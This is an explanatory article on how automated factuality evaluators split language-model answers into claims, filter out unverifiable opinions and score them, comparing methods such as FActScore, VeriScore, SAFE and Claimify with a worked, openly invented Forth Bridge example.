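# Unverifiable, subjective and long-tail claims in automated factuality evaluation

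## How do automated evaluators check a long answer, and which claims defeat them?

Automated factuality evaluation uses software to estimate how much of a language model's writing is true. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its longer replies usually mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on the whole answer hides that mixture, so most evaluators break the answer into short claims, look up evidence for each one and report the share that the evidence supports.

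Researchers rank models by such scores. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying the Verifiers* that developers also use these checkers to supply the reward signal when training models to be more factual. The method works well for statements of fact such as a date of birth, but much less well for opinions, forecasts, technical judgements and statements about little-known people. How an evaluator handles these can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

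### The three steps

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, divide the work into decomposition, retrieval and verification. Suppose that someone asks a model about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and receives this invented answer:

> The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. Thomas Telford designed it. The steel in its main tubes resists fatigue cracking better than the wrought iron of the day. Agnes Dallow kept the accounts of the builders' sick fund. It is the most beautiful railway bridge in Britain, and it will still carry trains in 2100.

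Dallow is fictitious, but suppose she existed and did keep the accounts, and the only record of it is one handwritten ledger in a local archive. She is then a long-tail entity, meaning a person, place, organisation or thing about which few texts exist.

Decomposition splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. This answer yields six. The evaluator also has to replace "it" with "the Forth Bridge", because a later step processes each claim separately. Song and colleagues found that FActScore, the evaluator of Min and colleagues, leaves pronouns in place and produces claims about an unnamed "his". Song and colleagues also report that SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search, adds a separate revision step to repair such references. Their own evaluator, VeriScore, instead gives the neighbouring sentences to the model that extracts the claims.

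Evaluators can split an answer into too many claims. SAFE split a passage about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into claims including that it is a place, that it is a museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Some long claims cannot be split without losing the connection they assert, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

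Some evaluators then apply a verifiable-claim filter, which selects the statements to check. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, those that evidence could plausibly show to be true or false. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline called VERIFY that sorts the pieces of an answer into facts, claims, instructions, disclaimers, questions and other types, and checks only the facts and claims.

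The evaluator then retrieves evidence from a knowledge source, the body of text against which it checks claims. The automated version of FActScore takes five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person in question. VeriScore submits the claim itself to Google and keeps the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. VERIFY refines its query over five rounds, reading the snippets each time. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write more than a million encyclopedia articles from memory. To find evidence, they searched only for the name of each article's subject, so that the article's wording could not affect what they found.

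In the last step a judge, usually another language model, compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. For the bridge the results might look like this:

| Claim | What retrieval brings back | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | Many pages with that date | Supported |
| Thomas Telford designed the Forth Bridge. | Pages that name John Fowler and Benjamin Baker | Refuted |
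| The steel in its main tubes resists fatigue cracking better than the wrought iron of the day. | Descriptions of both metals, but no comparison under repeated loading | Unsettled |
| Agnes Dallow kept the accounts of the builders' sick fund. | Nothing about her | Unsettled |
| It is the most beautiful railway bridge in Britain. | Praise and criticism | Unsettled, unless a filter removes the claim first |
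| It will still carry trains in 2100. | Maintenance plans | Unsettled, unless a filter removes the claim first |

The design remains standard. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines alongside two faster descendants: VeriFastScore, which trains one small model to extract and verify claims in roughly a single pass, and FaStFact, which skips some searches when the model is already confident. Both still need a way to handle the last four claims in the table.

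### FActScore and its assumptions

FActScore gave the procedure its best-known formula. Let *y* be a model's answer, *A<sub>y</sub>* the list of atomic claims in it and *C* the knowledge source. The score of the answer is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The bracket equals 1 if *C* supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so *f(y)* is the fraction of claims that *C* supports. A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts it answers. Because the score excludes refusals and doesn't penalize answers for omitting facts they should have included, a model can raise its score by saying less.

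In the formula, *C* is a particular source that users of the score consider trustworthy. Min and colleagues measure whether this source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense. The Dallow claim earns nothing when checked against Wikipedia and full credit when checked against the local archive. Both results are correct under the definition, though only the second matches what happened. A score of 60% thus means that the chosen source supports 60% of the claims, and reading it as the share of true statements adds an assumption about how complete the source is.

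The definition needs three assumptions, which the paper states openly:

1. Whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate.
2. Every claim carries equal weight.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against English Wikipedia, because this pairing satisfies the assumptions reasonably well. Biographies consist largely of specific, objective statements, and researchers can vary their subjects' nationality, profession and fame. Wikipedia covers people fairly widely and is mostly consistent. Min and colleagues say the method does not apply where facts are nuanced, open-ended or debatable, or where the source's texts often conflict.

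Even in this favourable case, the first assumption holds only approximately. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI, a system that combines a language model with a search engine. About 70% of the disagreements came from claims whose support was debatable. One was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article describes him as one, but according to the text, somebody else had invented the metal detector decades earlier. Another 5% of the disagreements came from contradictions within Wikipedia, such as two starting years for the same ambassador.

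Claims are weighted equally more for convenience than because evidence supports it. The Longwood House passage adds four entries to the average, when a more careful split would add one or two. Naming the wrong designer lowers the bridge answer's score exactly as much as naming the wrong bookkeeper.

### What the verdicts mean

FActScore has no verdict for unsettled claims. Its human annotators chose between *Supported*, *Not-supported* and *Irrelevant*, and they used *Not-supported* both for claims that Wikipedia contradicted and for claims it didn't cover. In the automated version, the judge can only label a claim true or false.

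Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's *Not-supported* claims. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. Rejecting another seven required reading the whole page, often because it did not mention something that it should have if the claim were true. Five were subjective, three were annotation errors, and the remaining two were an irrelevant claim and an inconsistency in Wikipedia itself. An omission is stronger evidence in some of these cases than in others. If neither an actress's page nor a film's page mentions the other, that is decent evidence that she did not appear in the film, but the lack of any charitable donations on an actor's page is hardly evidence that the actor made none.

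VeriScore defines its verdicts more finely, treating a claim as a set of meaningful parts, such as who founded a company, when and where. A claim is supported if every part has some evidence for it and none against it. It is contradicted if at least one part has evidence against it and none for it. It is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or has evidence on both sides. The last two conditions overlap, because a claim with one contradicted part and one unmentioned part satisfies both. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to whole sentences in long research reports and removes the overlap by giving contradiction precedence. A sentence is *Contradictory* if any part is contradicted, and otherwise *Inconclusive* if any part is unresolved.

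Song and colleagues merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, *unsupported*, because their annotators found very few direct contradictions. Saeed and Razniewski kept *refuted* and *insufficient* separate. The distinction is useful because a model that states falsehoods needs a different remedy from one that states things nobody wrote down, and a merged category hides which problem a model has.

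Even a separate category for unsettled claims can mix those with inconclusive evidence and those for which the search found none. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reserves its *uncertain* verdict for claims that have relevant evidence but are not resolved by it. The steel claim fits that definition, but the Dallow claim does not, because the search found nothing on it.

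### Why a claim stays unchecked or unsettled

A hypothetical checker can help identify why an evaluator fails on a claim. This checker has access to every existing text and expertise in every field, and it works at the reference time, the date as of which it judges claims true or false. If even this checker couldn't determine whether the claim is true, the obstacle lies in the claim; otherwise, it lies in the evaluator.

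The ideal checker cannot settle the beauty claim, because it has no agreed truth value, or the claim about 2100, because its truth is not yet fixed. Moving the reference time to 2101 would turn the forecast into an ordinary historical statement but would not make the opinion checkable.

The ideal checker also cannot verify vague claims. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give the example of a claim that two graphics cards differ in memory bandwidth by a "relatively small" amount. Both bandwidths are easy to find, but the claim does not define what counts as small. In Song and colleagues' data, an annotator could not verify that a journal had published "a systematic review" on nicotine in 2019, because the claim did not identify the review. Splitting an answer into separate claims can also introduce vagueness. Seo and colleagues discarded the statement "This is not considered overpopulation" because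 it was unclear what "this" referred to. The reference may well have been clear in the original text, in which case the split caused the problem, not the answering model.

The ideal checker succeeds with the steel claim, since a metallurgist with the right test data could reach a verdict. Whether a claim needs more expertise depends on who is judging it, and even a small gap in knowledge can matter. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues gave reports on AI systems that look up documents to a doctoral researcher who specialised in another method for language models, and the work became slower and less accurate. Relying on search snippets makes the problem worse. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a karate championship "solidified" his reputation. One snippet can confirm the victory and another the reputation, but together they don't show that the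 first contributed to the second, and judging that takes a reader who knows the history.

The ideal checker can also settle the Dallow claim, by opening the ledger. A real evaluator fails because its knowledge source contains no text that mentions her. If the ledger had burned, even the ideal checker would fail, although the claim would be just as true. The missing-text category therefore ranges from claims that a better search would settle to claims that nobody can settle any more.

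It is hard to say how often each cause is responsible, and the available counts are small. Song and colleagues followed up 15 inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too unspecific to check. Reading the full web page instead of the snippet confirmed only one. For the other 12, further searching found only a weak contradiction of one claim.

Seo and colleagues have a larger sample but a narrower task, in which the checker sees one document and decides whether a statement follows from it. They found 159 ambiguous cases among 1,749 and assigned each to its main cause:

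- Incomplete or indirect information in the document accounted for 37.7%.
- Wording with several reasonable readings accounted for 29.6%.
- Background knowledge that the document did not supply accounted for 20.1%.
- Questions of rounding, such as whether 1000.3 supports 1000, accounted for 10.1%.

The remaining 2.5% fitted none of these. So wording was the main cause in fewer than a third of the cases, even after a filter had removed the statements that looked unverifiable.

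Judges also fail when they have sufficient evidence, regardless of how difficult the claim is. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines 33 claims that ended as "not enough information" although the judge had the complete reference evidence. In some cases the judge itself abstained, and in a similar number a later validation step converted its verdict into an abstention. Five of those conversions happened after the judge correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted but entered "supported" as its verdict. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the checking of medical answers, where underconfident verifiers treat decisive evidence as no evidence. It also describes verifiers that express certainty on partial or ambiguous evidence, so a definite verdict does not guarantee that the evidence was sufficient.

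Some abstentions are harder to classify as errors. In one group, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference label was *refuted*, but the judge answered that the passages contained no information about the event itself. Whether a fabricated origin refutes a story depends on the evaluation's rules, which could reasonably be written either way.

### Two ways out of the score

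An evaluator can exclude a claim from the score before checking it, by filtering it out, or after checking it, by dropping unsettled verdicts. *DeepFact* distinguishes these cases by labelling a sentence *None* if it contains only opinion, vague speculation or moral judgement, and *Inconclusive* if it makes a factual claim that the evidence does not settle.

The bridge answer makes six claims, one of which is supported, so it scores 17% with no filter and every unsettled claim counted as an error. Filtering out the opinion and the forecast leaves four claims and raises the strict score, supported claims divided by all checked claims, to 25%. The decided-only score, supported claims divided by supported plus refuted claims, also excludes the claims about steel and Dallow and comes to 50%. Saeed and Razniewski publish both scores for their encyclopedia, as *true rate* and *precision* respectively.

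Under decided-only scoring, the filter would have made no difference to this answer if the judge had left the opinion and the forecast unsettled, since both would have been excluded anyway. But a judge that finds a travel page with the same praise for the bridge may well return *supported*, and the opinion then counts as a fact. The filter guards against this, but it may also discard a claim that evidence could have refuted.

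A claim can also lower the score without being checked. FActScore's annotators used *Irrelevant* for statements they thought should be removed without validation. For ChatGPT, the published breakdown is 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% refusals. The published score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the total without refusals, so the irrelevant claims counted as errors. Without them, the score would be about 64.5%.

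## How do evaluators decide which statements to check?

FActScore does not filter out unverifiable claims. This matters little for biographies, but answers to open questions also contain advice, comparisons, speculation and remarks to the user. An evaluator that checks all of these will count some harmless sentences as factual errors. In an example from Song and colleagues, an answer compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. No source will confirm the comparison, so it lowers the score.

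Designers who filter out unverifiable content must decide what counts as verifiable, and their decisions differ. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran several methods on the same 6,490 sentences. VeriScore extracted about 7,500 claims from 40% of the sentences, while SAFE extracted about 24,000 from 99% of them.

### From check-worthy claims to verifiable ones

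Earlier researchers mostly looked for check-worthy claims, those that deserve a fact-checker's time. According to Metropolitansky and Larson, the criteria for check-worthiness included public interest, potential harm and relevance to a topic such as the environment. These criteria help people who face more political speeches and social media posts than they can check, but they are less suited to scoring a whole answer. Few journalists would investigate whether the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, but a model that gets the year wrong has made a factual error. Check-worthiness is also subjective, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that political and social context shapes it.

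AFaCTA, which Ni and colleagues published in 2024 to help human annotators, does not consider whether a claim is important. It gives each sentence to a language model under several prompts and takes a majority vote on whether the sentence contains objective information. The underlying idea, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues summarise it, is that a claim is verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a search for evidence. The claim that Agnes Dallow kept the accounts of the builders' sick fund is verifiable in this sense because it names a person, a task and a fund. A fact-checker would know what to look for, even though the only proof is in a local archive.

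AFaCTA labels whole sentences. If a sentence joins a date to a compliment, both pass or both fail. Later filters try to separate them.

### VeriScore's definition and sliding window

VeriScore extracts claims and filters out unverifiable ones in a single step. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with all the modifiers needed to identify the people, things or events involved. An event is a change of state, such as Jensen Huang founding Nvidia in California in 1993. A state is a condition that holds, such as Westborough being a town in Massachusetts. Times and places count as modifiers, so the founding of Nvidia is one claim rather than three.

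The extraction works as follows:

1. The program marks one sentence of the answer as the focus.
2. It adds up to three sentences before the focus and up to one after it as context. If the text answers a question, the program also puts the question in front. For other texts it adds the first sentence of the paragraph when the paragraph has more than five sentences.
3. A language model, guided by worked examples in its prompt, lists the verifiable claims in the marked sentence. It uses the context to replace pronouns and fill in missing names, dates and places. If it finds nothing to check, it returns "No verifiable claim".
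4. The program moves to the next sentence and repeats the process.

VeriScore excludes subjective opinions, advice and fictional stories from the claims it checks. If an answer about the Forth Bridge praises its beauty, the model that extracts claims should skip that praise.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues object that a fixed-size window can miss information from much earlier in an answer. Adding the question or the first sentence of the paragraph to the window only partly solves this. The objection applies less to the cheaper version of VeriScore, for which Song and colleagues trained a small open model to extract claims, because that model sees the entire answer while it works through the sentences.

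The definition is harder to fix, and Song and colleagues call it a working definition, not a formal one. They note that the claim about Chuck Norris's "solidified" reputation is hard to fit to the definition as well as hard to verify. It could describe a single state of solidifying, or it could describe one event (the victory) and two states (the solidifying and his being among the best martial artists in the world). The definition does not determine which reading is right, so two careful people could extract different claims from the same sentence.

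*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh et al., 2025) states the definition with a longer list of exclusions: personal experiences, subjective opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions. Excluding personal experiences shows that the boundary is partly practical. "My grandpa assembled a TV" is true or false, and a relative could probably confirm or deny it, but it couldn't be checked with a web search.

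They also require that a claim be verifiable against reliable external sources, such as Wikipedia. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude the Dallow claim, which easily meets the original definition. VeriScore's extraction model could not apply it strictly, because it extracts claims before the search, without access to the sources. VeriFastScore's model has the search results when it extracts claims, so it could omit a claim because the search found nothing about it. The claim would then be left out of the score instead of counting as unsupported.

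### VERIFY's unit types

VERIFY splits the answer first and filters afterwards. A language model reads the whole answer, breaks it into units and gives each unit one of seven labels. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues define them roughly like this:

| Label | What it covers | Does VERIFY check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Objective information that evidence can prove | Yes |
| Claim | An assertion that expresses a position or viewpoint | Yes |
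| Instruction | Directions for doing something | No |
| Data format | Code, equations, tables and other structured content | No |
| Meta statement | Disclaimers and other remarks about the answer or the model | No |
| Question | A query | No |
| Other | Anything else | No |

A second prompt then rewrites the facts and claims so that each makes sense alone, changing as little as possible.

One worked example in the labelling prompt compares two graphics cards. It labels the statement that one card has more processing cores as a *Fact*, the statement that the card is powerful as a *Claim*, and the advice to consider power consumption as an *Instruction*. The boundary between *Fact* and *Claim* is loose. Another example labels calling a company a "leading" chemical company as a *Fact*, but calling it "reputable" as a *Claim*. This doesn't affect which units VERIFY checks, since it checks both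 types.

VERIFY therefore removes statements mainly for their role in the conversation, such as giving an instruction or asking a question, and keeps many opinions. The praise for the Forth Bridge expresses a viewpoint, so by the definitions above VERIFY would check it, whereas VeriScore would drop it. VERIFY relies more on its judge, which can label a unit *undecidable* when the evidence is inconclusive.

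Excluding structured content also carries a risk, because people put facts in tables and code. Rajendhran and colleagues describe an answer written as a letter in the data format JSON, which attributed a saying about courage to Admiral Chester Nimitz. VeriScore found no verifiable claim in it, but VeriFastScore extracted the attribution, which is a checkable statement about what someone said.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues apply another filter before any model answers. To build FactBench, they had a language model sort users' prompts into requests for facts about the world, requests to stay true to a supplied text, and everything else. Requests for facts, which they call verifiable prompts, made up 45.8%. The benchmark excludes translation, role play and arithmetic. A FactBench score therefore describes only answers to questions that invite checkable statements.

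### Claimify's three stages

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences and processes each one in three stages.

Claimify's first stage, selection, gives a language model the sentence, the question and up to five sentences on either side. The model can reject the sentence as having no verifiable content, keep it unchanged, or rewrite it to remove the unverifiable parts. Claimify runs this stage three times and passes the sentence to the next stage if the model identifies verifiable content in at least two runs.

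The rewriting option is useful because many sentences mix verifiable and unverifiable content. The model removed the adjective from a sentence about neutron stars spinning at "mind blowing" speeds of up to 600 rotations per second, but kept the number. In a sentence about organisms under threat, it kept the list of threats and removed the remark that the organisms might not survive much longer. It rejected a sentence saying that many archaeological discoveries this century have changed our understanding of history, on the grounds that the sentence introduced the examples that followed without identifying any itself.

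In the second stage, disambiguation, the model looks for sentences with more than one meaning. Some contain a phrase with an unclear reference, such as "next year" in a text without a date, and others have grammar that permits two readings. For example, if a sentence says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, AI may have advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. The model resolves the ambiguity if the context would lead a group of readers to agree on one interpretation. Otherwise, Claimify excludes the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear.

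Claimify gives up some checkable content to avoid checking a misreading of an answer. One excluded fragment mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or created the project. A fact-checker could confirm the date of the announcement on either reading, but Claimify discards it with the rest of the fragment.

The last stage, decomposition, turns each remaining sentence into separate claims. The model puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark this information as less reliable than what the sentence states directly.

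Missing context can change a verdict even when a claim looks complete. Suppose an answer includes the statement that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, but the extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations". A search may show that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and the judge then rejects a claim that was not in the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson tested for this by comparing each claim with a version that included as much context as possible. Using Google Search, they obtained acceptable results for 80.6% of Claimify's claims and 78.3% of VeriScore's, a small difference given how differently the two methods select claims.

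Even Claimify's wider window can leave out the text needed to tell whether a statement is checkable. For example, the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be a recommendation to businesses or a report of what one company did. The list's introduction may show which it is, but in a long list it may be more than five sentences away.

### SAFE's relevance check

SAFE also filters claims, but for relevance to the question rather than verifiability. After extracting and revising the claims, it asks a language model whether each one is worth checking. Its designers justify this step with a hypothetical example in which a model asked about the Eiffel Tower says that the Nile is in Egypt.

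Song and colleagues report that they never saw answers of this kind in their experiments. They ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and inspected what the relevance check removed. The check removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of those removed were relevant, so it wrongly discarded about 6% of all the claims in this small sample. The other removals were tautologies, such as a castle being itself, or were not claims at all. One wrongly discarded claim gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily, which the answer had mentioned as an example when asked about beautifully decorated castles.

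A claim in the bridge answer can also be verifiable but irrelevant to the question. If the user had asked only about the bridge's engineering, a relevance check might remove the Dallow claim, although it is as verifiable as before. Removing it may be reasonable when judging whether the answer is useful, but is harder to defend when judging whether the model writes true things, since a model can make up a bookkeeper in an aside as easily as in the main point.

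### How well the filters perform

Song and colleagues compared VeriScore with SAFE by having three hired annotators judge the lists of claims each method produced for 120 texts. The texts were shortened to about 300 words and came from eight sources, 15 from each, including Wikipedia, biographies, history answers, personal anecdotes and short stories. For each text, the annotators chose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. Of the 360 judgements, only 26 favoured SAFE, and the annotators marked 19 of those as difficult. All three annotators agreed on 99 of the texts, and their Fleiss kappa was 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

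The annotators clearly preferred VeriScore's lists of claims, but the comparison was a fairly easy test. To save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, so they compared VeriScore's filter with almost no filter. The annotators disliked SAFE's lists for including everything, from personal experiences to statements such as "3.2 is a number". Their preference supports filtering in general, but it gives little information about how many checkable claims VeriScore leaves out, because annotators can prefer a short, clean list even when it misses many of them.

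Song and colleagues also tested VeriScore by counting how many verifiable claims it extracted per sentence from GPT-4's answers to 200 prompts of each kind. Stories yielded 0.03, or about one claim in a story of average length. ShareGPT conversations, which users had shared from ChatGPT, yielded 0.92, simple explanations 1.71, history answers 1.90, biographies 2.08 and continuations of non-fiction books 2.31. This order is sensible, and a filter that ignored content would be unlikely to produce it. But nobody recorded how many verifiable claims the answers actually contained, so the counts can't be checked against a true number.

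Metropolitansky and Larson made such a comparison using 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. They had people label whether each sentence contained a factual claim. After they removed malformed sentences and those that Claimify classified as too ambiguous, 5,900 remained, of which 63% contained a factual claim. They ran six methods on this text, all with the language model GPT-4o. Besides those already described, the six included DnD, which splits sentences and adds context without filtering, and Factcheck-GPT, which sorts sentences into factual claims, opinions, non-claims and others. The two error columns below follow from the recall and specificity reported in the paper.

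| Method | Accuracy | Checkable sentences discarded | Uncheckable sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 91.8% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| AFaCTA | 81.6% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 81.5% | 3.9% | 43.5% |
| VeriScore | 79.0% | 32.2% | 2.1% |
| SAFE | 65.0% | 0.5% | 93.5% |
| DnD | 63.7% | 0.4% | 97.3% |

A program that kept every sentence would reach 63% accuracy on this text, so SAFE and DnD do almost no filtering. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT discard few factual sentences but keep around two-fifths of the non-factual ones. Almost everything VeriScore keeps is checkable, but it leaves out nearly a third of the sentences that contain something to check.

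The gap is wider when coverage is measured within sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson used a language model to divide each sentence into pieces of information and check which pieces the extracted claims covered. VeriScore covered 56% of the verifiable pieces, compared with 88% for Claimify and 87% for SAFE. When they reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they found the division satisfactory in 95% of them and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. A large measurement error is therefore unlikely, though Metropolitansky and Larson also designed Claimify.

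In both studies, the researchers who ran the test had developed the winning method. Metropolitansky and Larson also excluded sentences that Claimify had left uninterpreted, because they could not know what it would have extracted from them. This exclusion matters little because, apart from malformed sentences, it removed only about 1% of the sentences. The labels could matter more, because when two annotators disagreed, an author decided, using the same definition of a factual claim as Claimify. Some of VeriScore's supposed omissions may therefore reflect a narrower definition. For example, annotators were told to count a sentence calling someone's approach "valuable advice" as factual if it also reveals what the approach involves.

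Still, a 26-percentage-point difference in discarded sentences is too large for a few disputed labels to explain. VeriScore very probably leaves out many verifiable claims, at least when GPT-4o runs it on answers of this type.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore on VeriScore's results and compared the claims the two programs produced. With evidence retrieved for whole sentences, 83% of VeriFastScore's claims also appeared in VeriScore's output, and VeriFastScore reproduced 86% of VeriScore's claims. This shows that VeriFastScore imitates VeriScore well, but it can also repeat VeriScore's mistakes. For an answer about James Joyce's story "Araby", both programs treated interpretations of the story's symbols as verifiable claims and marked them unsupported. When the first author reviewed VeriFastScore's output for 21 answers by hand, claims were missing for 29% of the answers.

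The same instructions can also give different results with different models. GPT-4o, given three examples and asked to extract and verify claims together, missed 71% of the claims that VeriScore had found and extracted none from about 29% of the answers. To know which statements an evaluator will check, users therefore need to know which model runs it and how, as well as its name and definition.

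### Do people agree on what is verifiable?

The level of agreement among people limits how closely a filter can match human judgement. Metropolitansky and Larson measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Their three annotators, all familiar with language technology, received written guidelines with examples. They were asked to judge only whether someone could in principle verify a sentence, and to ignore whether it was true, whether it was relevant and whether evidence for it existed.

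Agreement between the annotators (alpha) was 0.44 in the first practice round. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.54 in the second round and 0.72 in the main study, so people can learn to apply a shared standard even though they do not start with one. Agreement was 0.86 for the 82% of sentences on which both annotators felt confident. For the other 18%, at least one annotator was unsure even after practice.

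Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found lower agreement among people who examined VERIFY's output. Two of three hired annotators judged whether each of 4,467 units, taken from 160 answers, was both verifiable and understandable by itself. Both said yes for 82.6% of the units, and Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.53. The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, because these annotators judged two requirements at once and saw only units that had already passed a filter.

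VERIFY was supposed to keep only verifiable, self-contained units, but for about one in six of the units it kept, at least one annotator disagreed. Some of these were remarks to the user, such as an offer to provide examples. Others didn't identify their subject, such as the statement that "she" had won a best actress award. The study does not measure how often VERIFY wrongly discarded units, because the annotators did not see the discarded ones.

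### How filter errors move the score

A correct filter leaves the bridge answer with four claims: one supported, one refuted and two unsettled. The table shows what happens when the filter makes one mistake.

| What the filter does | Strict score | Decided-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps exactly the four verifiable claims | 1/4 = 25% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Also keeps the opinion, and the judge leaves it unsettled | 1/5 = 20% | 1/2 = 50% |
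| Also keeps the opinion, and the judge calls it supported | 2/5 = 40% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Discards the steel claim | 1/3 = 33% | 1/2 = 50% |
| Discards the Telford claim | 1/3 = 33% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Discards the opening date | 0/3 = 0% | 0/1 = 0% |

Keeping an uncheckable statement lowers the strict score unless the judge accepts it. The effect of discarding a checkable statement depends on whether the statement was true. For example, discarding the Telford claim hides the answer's only demonstrable error and doubles the decided-only score.

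In a longer text, a filter that misses true and false claims at the same rate makes the score less precise but does not push it up or down. Keeping uncheckable statements lowers the score, because most of them end up unsupported. The error rates from the Copilot answers can be used to illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose a text has 100 sentences with one claim each, 63 of them checkable, and evidence supports 60% of the checkable claims and none of the others. An ideal filter would give a strict score of 60%. VeriScore's error rates would give 59%, Claimify's 56%, AFaCTA's 48% and SAFE's 39%. Under these assumptions, VeriScore comes closest to the right score even though it misses almost a third of the checkable sentences.

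A strict filter's advantage depends on the claims it misses being about as accurate as the rest, and they may not be. A filter is more likely to miss claims inside long or vague sentences, and Song and colleagues found that search results often fail to support long, complex claims. Metropolitansky and Larson count the sentences each filter misses but do not report how many were true. If the missed claims are false more often than the others, a strict filter makes a model look more accurate than it is.

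VeriScore's published score is also sensitive to the number of claims. It combines the share of checked claims that are supported with a measure of how much the answer says. If *S* is the number of supported claims, *C* the number of checked claims and *K* the median number of claims extracted from answers of that kind, then

$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

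with a score of zero if nothing is supported. When the filter discards a supported claim, *S* falls, so *R* falls too unless the answer has supported claims to spare.

Rajendhran and colleagues' formula for VeriFastScore differs slightly from VeriScore's. It calculates *R* from all extracted claims, as *C/K*, not only the supported ones. As a result, a filter error can raise the score. Suppose an answer makes three claims, all supported, and *K* is 12. Both formulas give 0.40. If the filter then lets through an opinion that the judge marks unsupported, VeriScore's formula gives 0.38, while VeriFastScore's gives 0.46.

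Mistakes by the filter do more harm when developers use it in training. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to list its claims with its confidence in each. A small language model checks whether the claims are relevant and verifiable and whether they match the first model's reasoning. In the last stage of training, an output that passes every check receives the number of correct claims minus 0.6 for every claim made, so ten claims with eight correct receive 2 points. An output that fails any check receives −1, however many of its claims are true. If the checker wrongly calls those ten claims unverifiable, the reward falls from 2 to −1, and repeated mistakes of this kind steer the model away from statements that evidence could have confirmed.

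## How should opinions and value judgements be treated?

Most filters aim to exclude opinions, but evidence can settle more of some value judgements than of others. They fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of statement | Example | What evidence can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bare opinion | The Forth Bridge is the most beautiful railway bridge in Britain. | Nothing |
| Reported opinion | A *Guardian* writer called the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements heroic. | Whether the writer did so |
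| Evaluative word with a measurable core | Two graphics cards differ in memory bandwidth by a relatively small amount. | The size of the difference |
| Fact and judgement in one sentence | A certain guidebook is a solid foundation for learning Debian, an operating system. | Whether the book covers Debian |

For a bare opinion such as "the bridge is beautiful", a judge can find people who agree and people who disagree. Counting them would show how popular the bridge is, but not whether it is beautiful.

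### Reported opinions

A report that someone holds an opinion is an ordinary factual claim, unless the model leaves out whose opinion it is. Wikipedia's article on Boseman quotes Steve Rose, a culture writer, who predicted in *The Guardian* that the actor's achievements would prove "as heroic as those of the characters he portrayed". PerplexityAI copied the sentence into a biography without mentioning Rose or the newspaper. The Wikipedia article supports the claim that Rose wrote this, but not the unattributed claim that Boseman's achievements will prove heroic.

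This was one of the five subjective claims (16.7%) among the 30 unsupported ones that Min and colleagues analysed. PerplexityAI often produced such claims by copying subjective text from Wikipedia. About 12% of the claims in its answers were unsupported. If a sixth of those were subjective, removing them would raise its FActScore from 71.5% to about 73%. With only 30 claims in the sample, the true gain could plausibly be from just under one point to about three. The analysis also left out claims that annotators had marked as supported, and some of those may be copied opinions too, since the source contains the same words.

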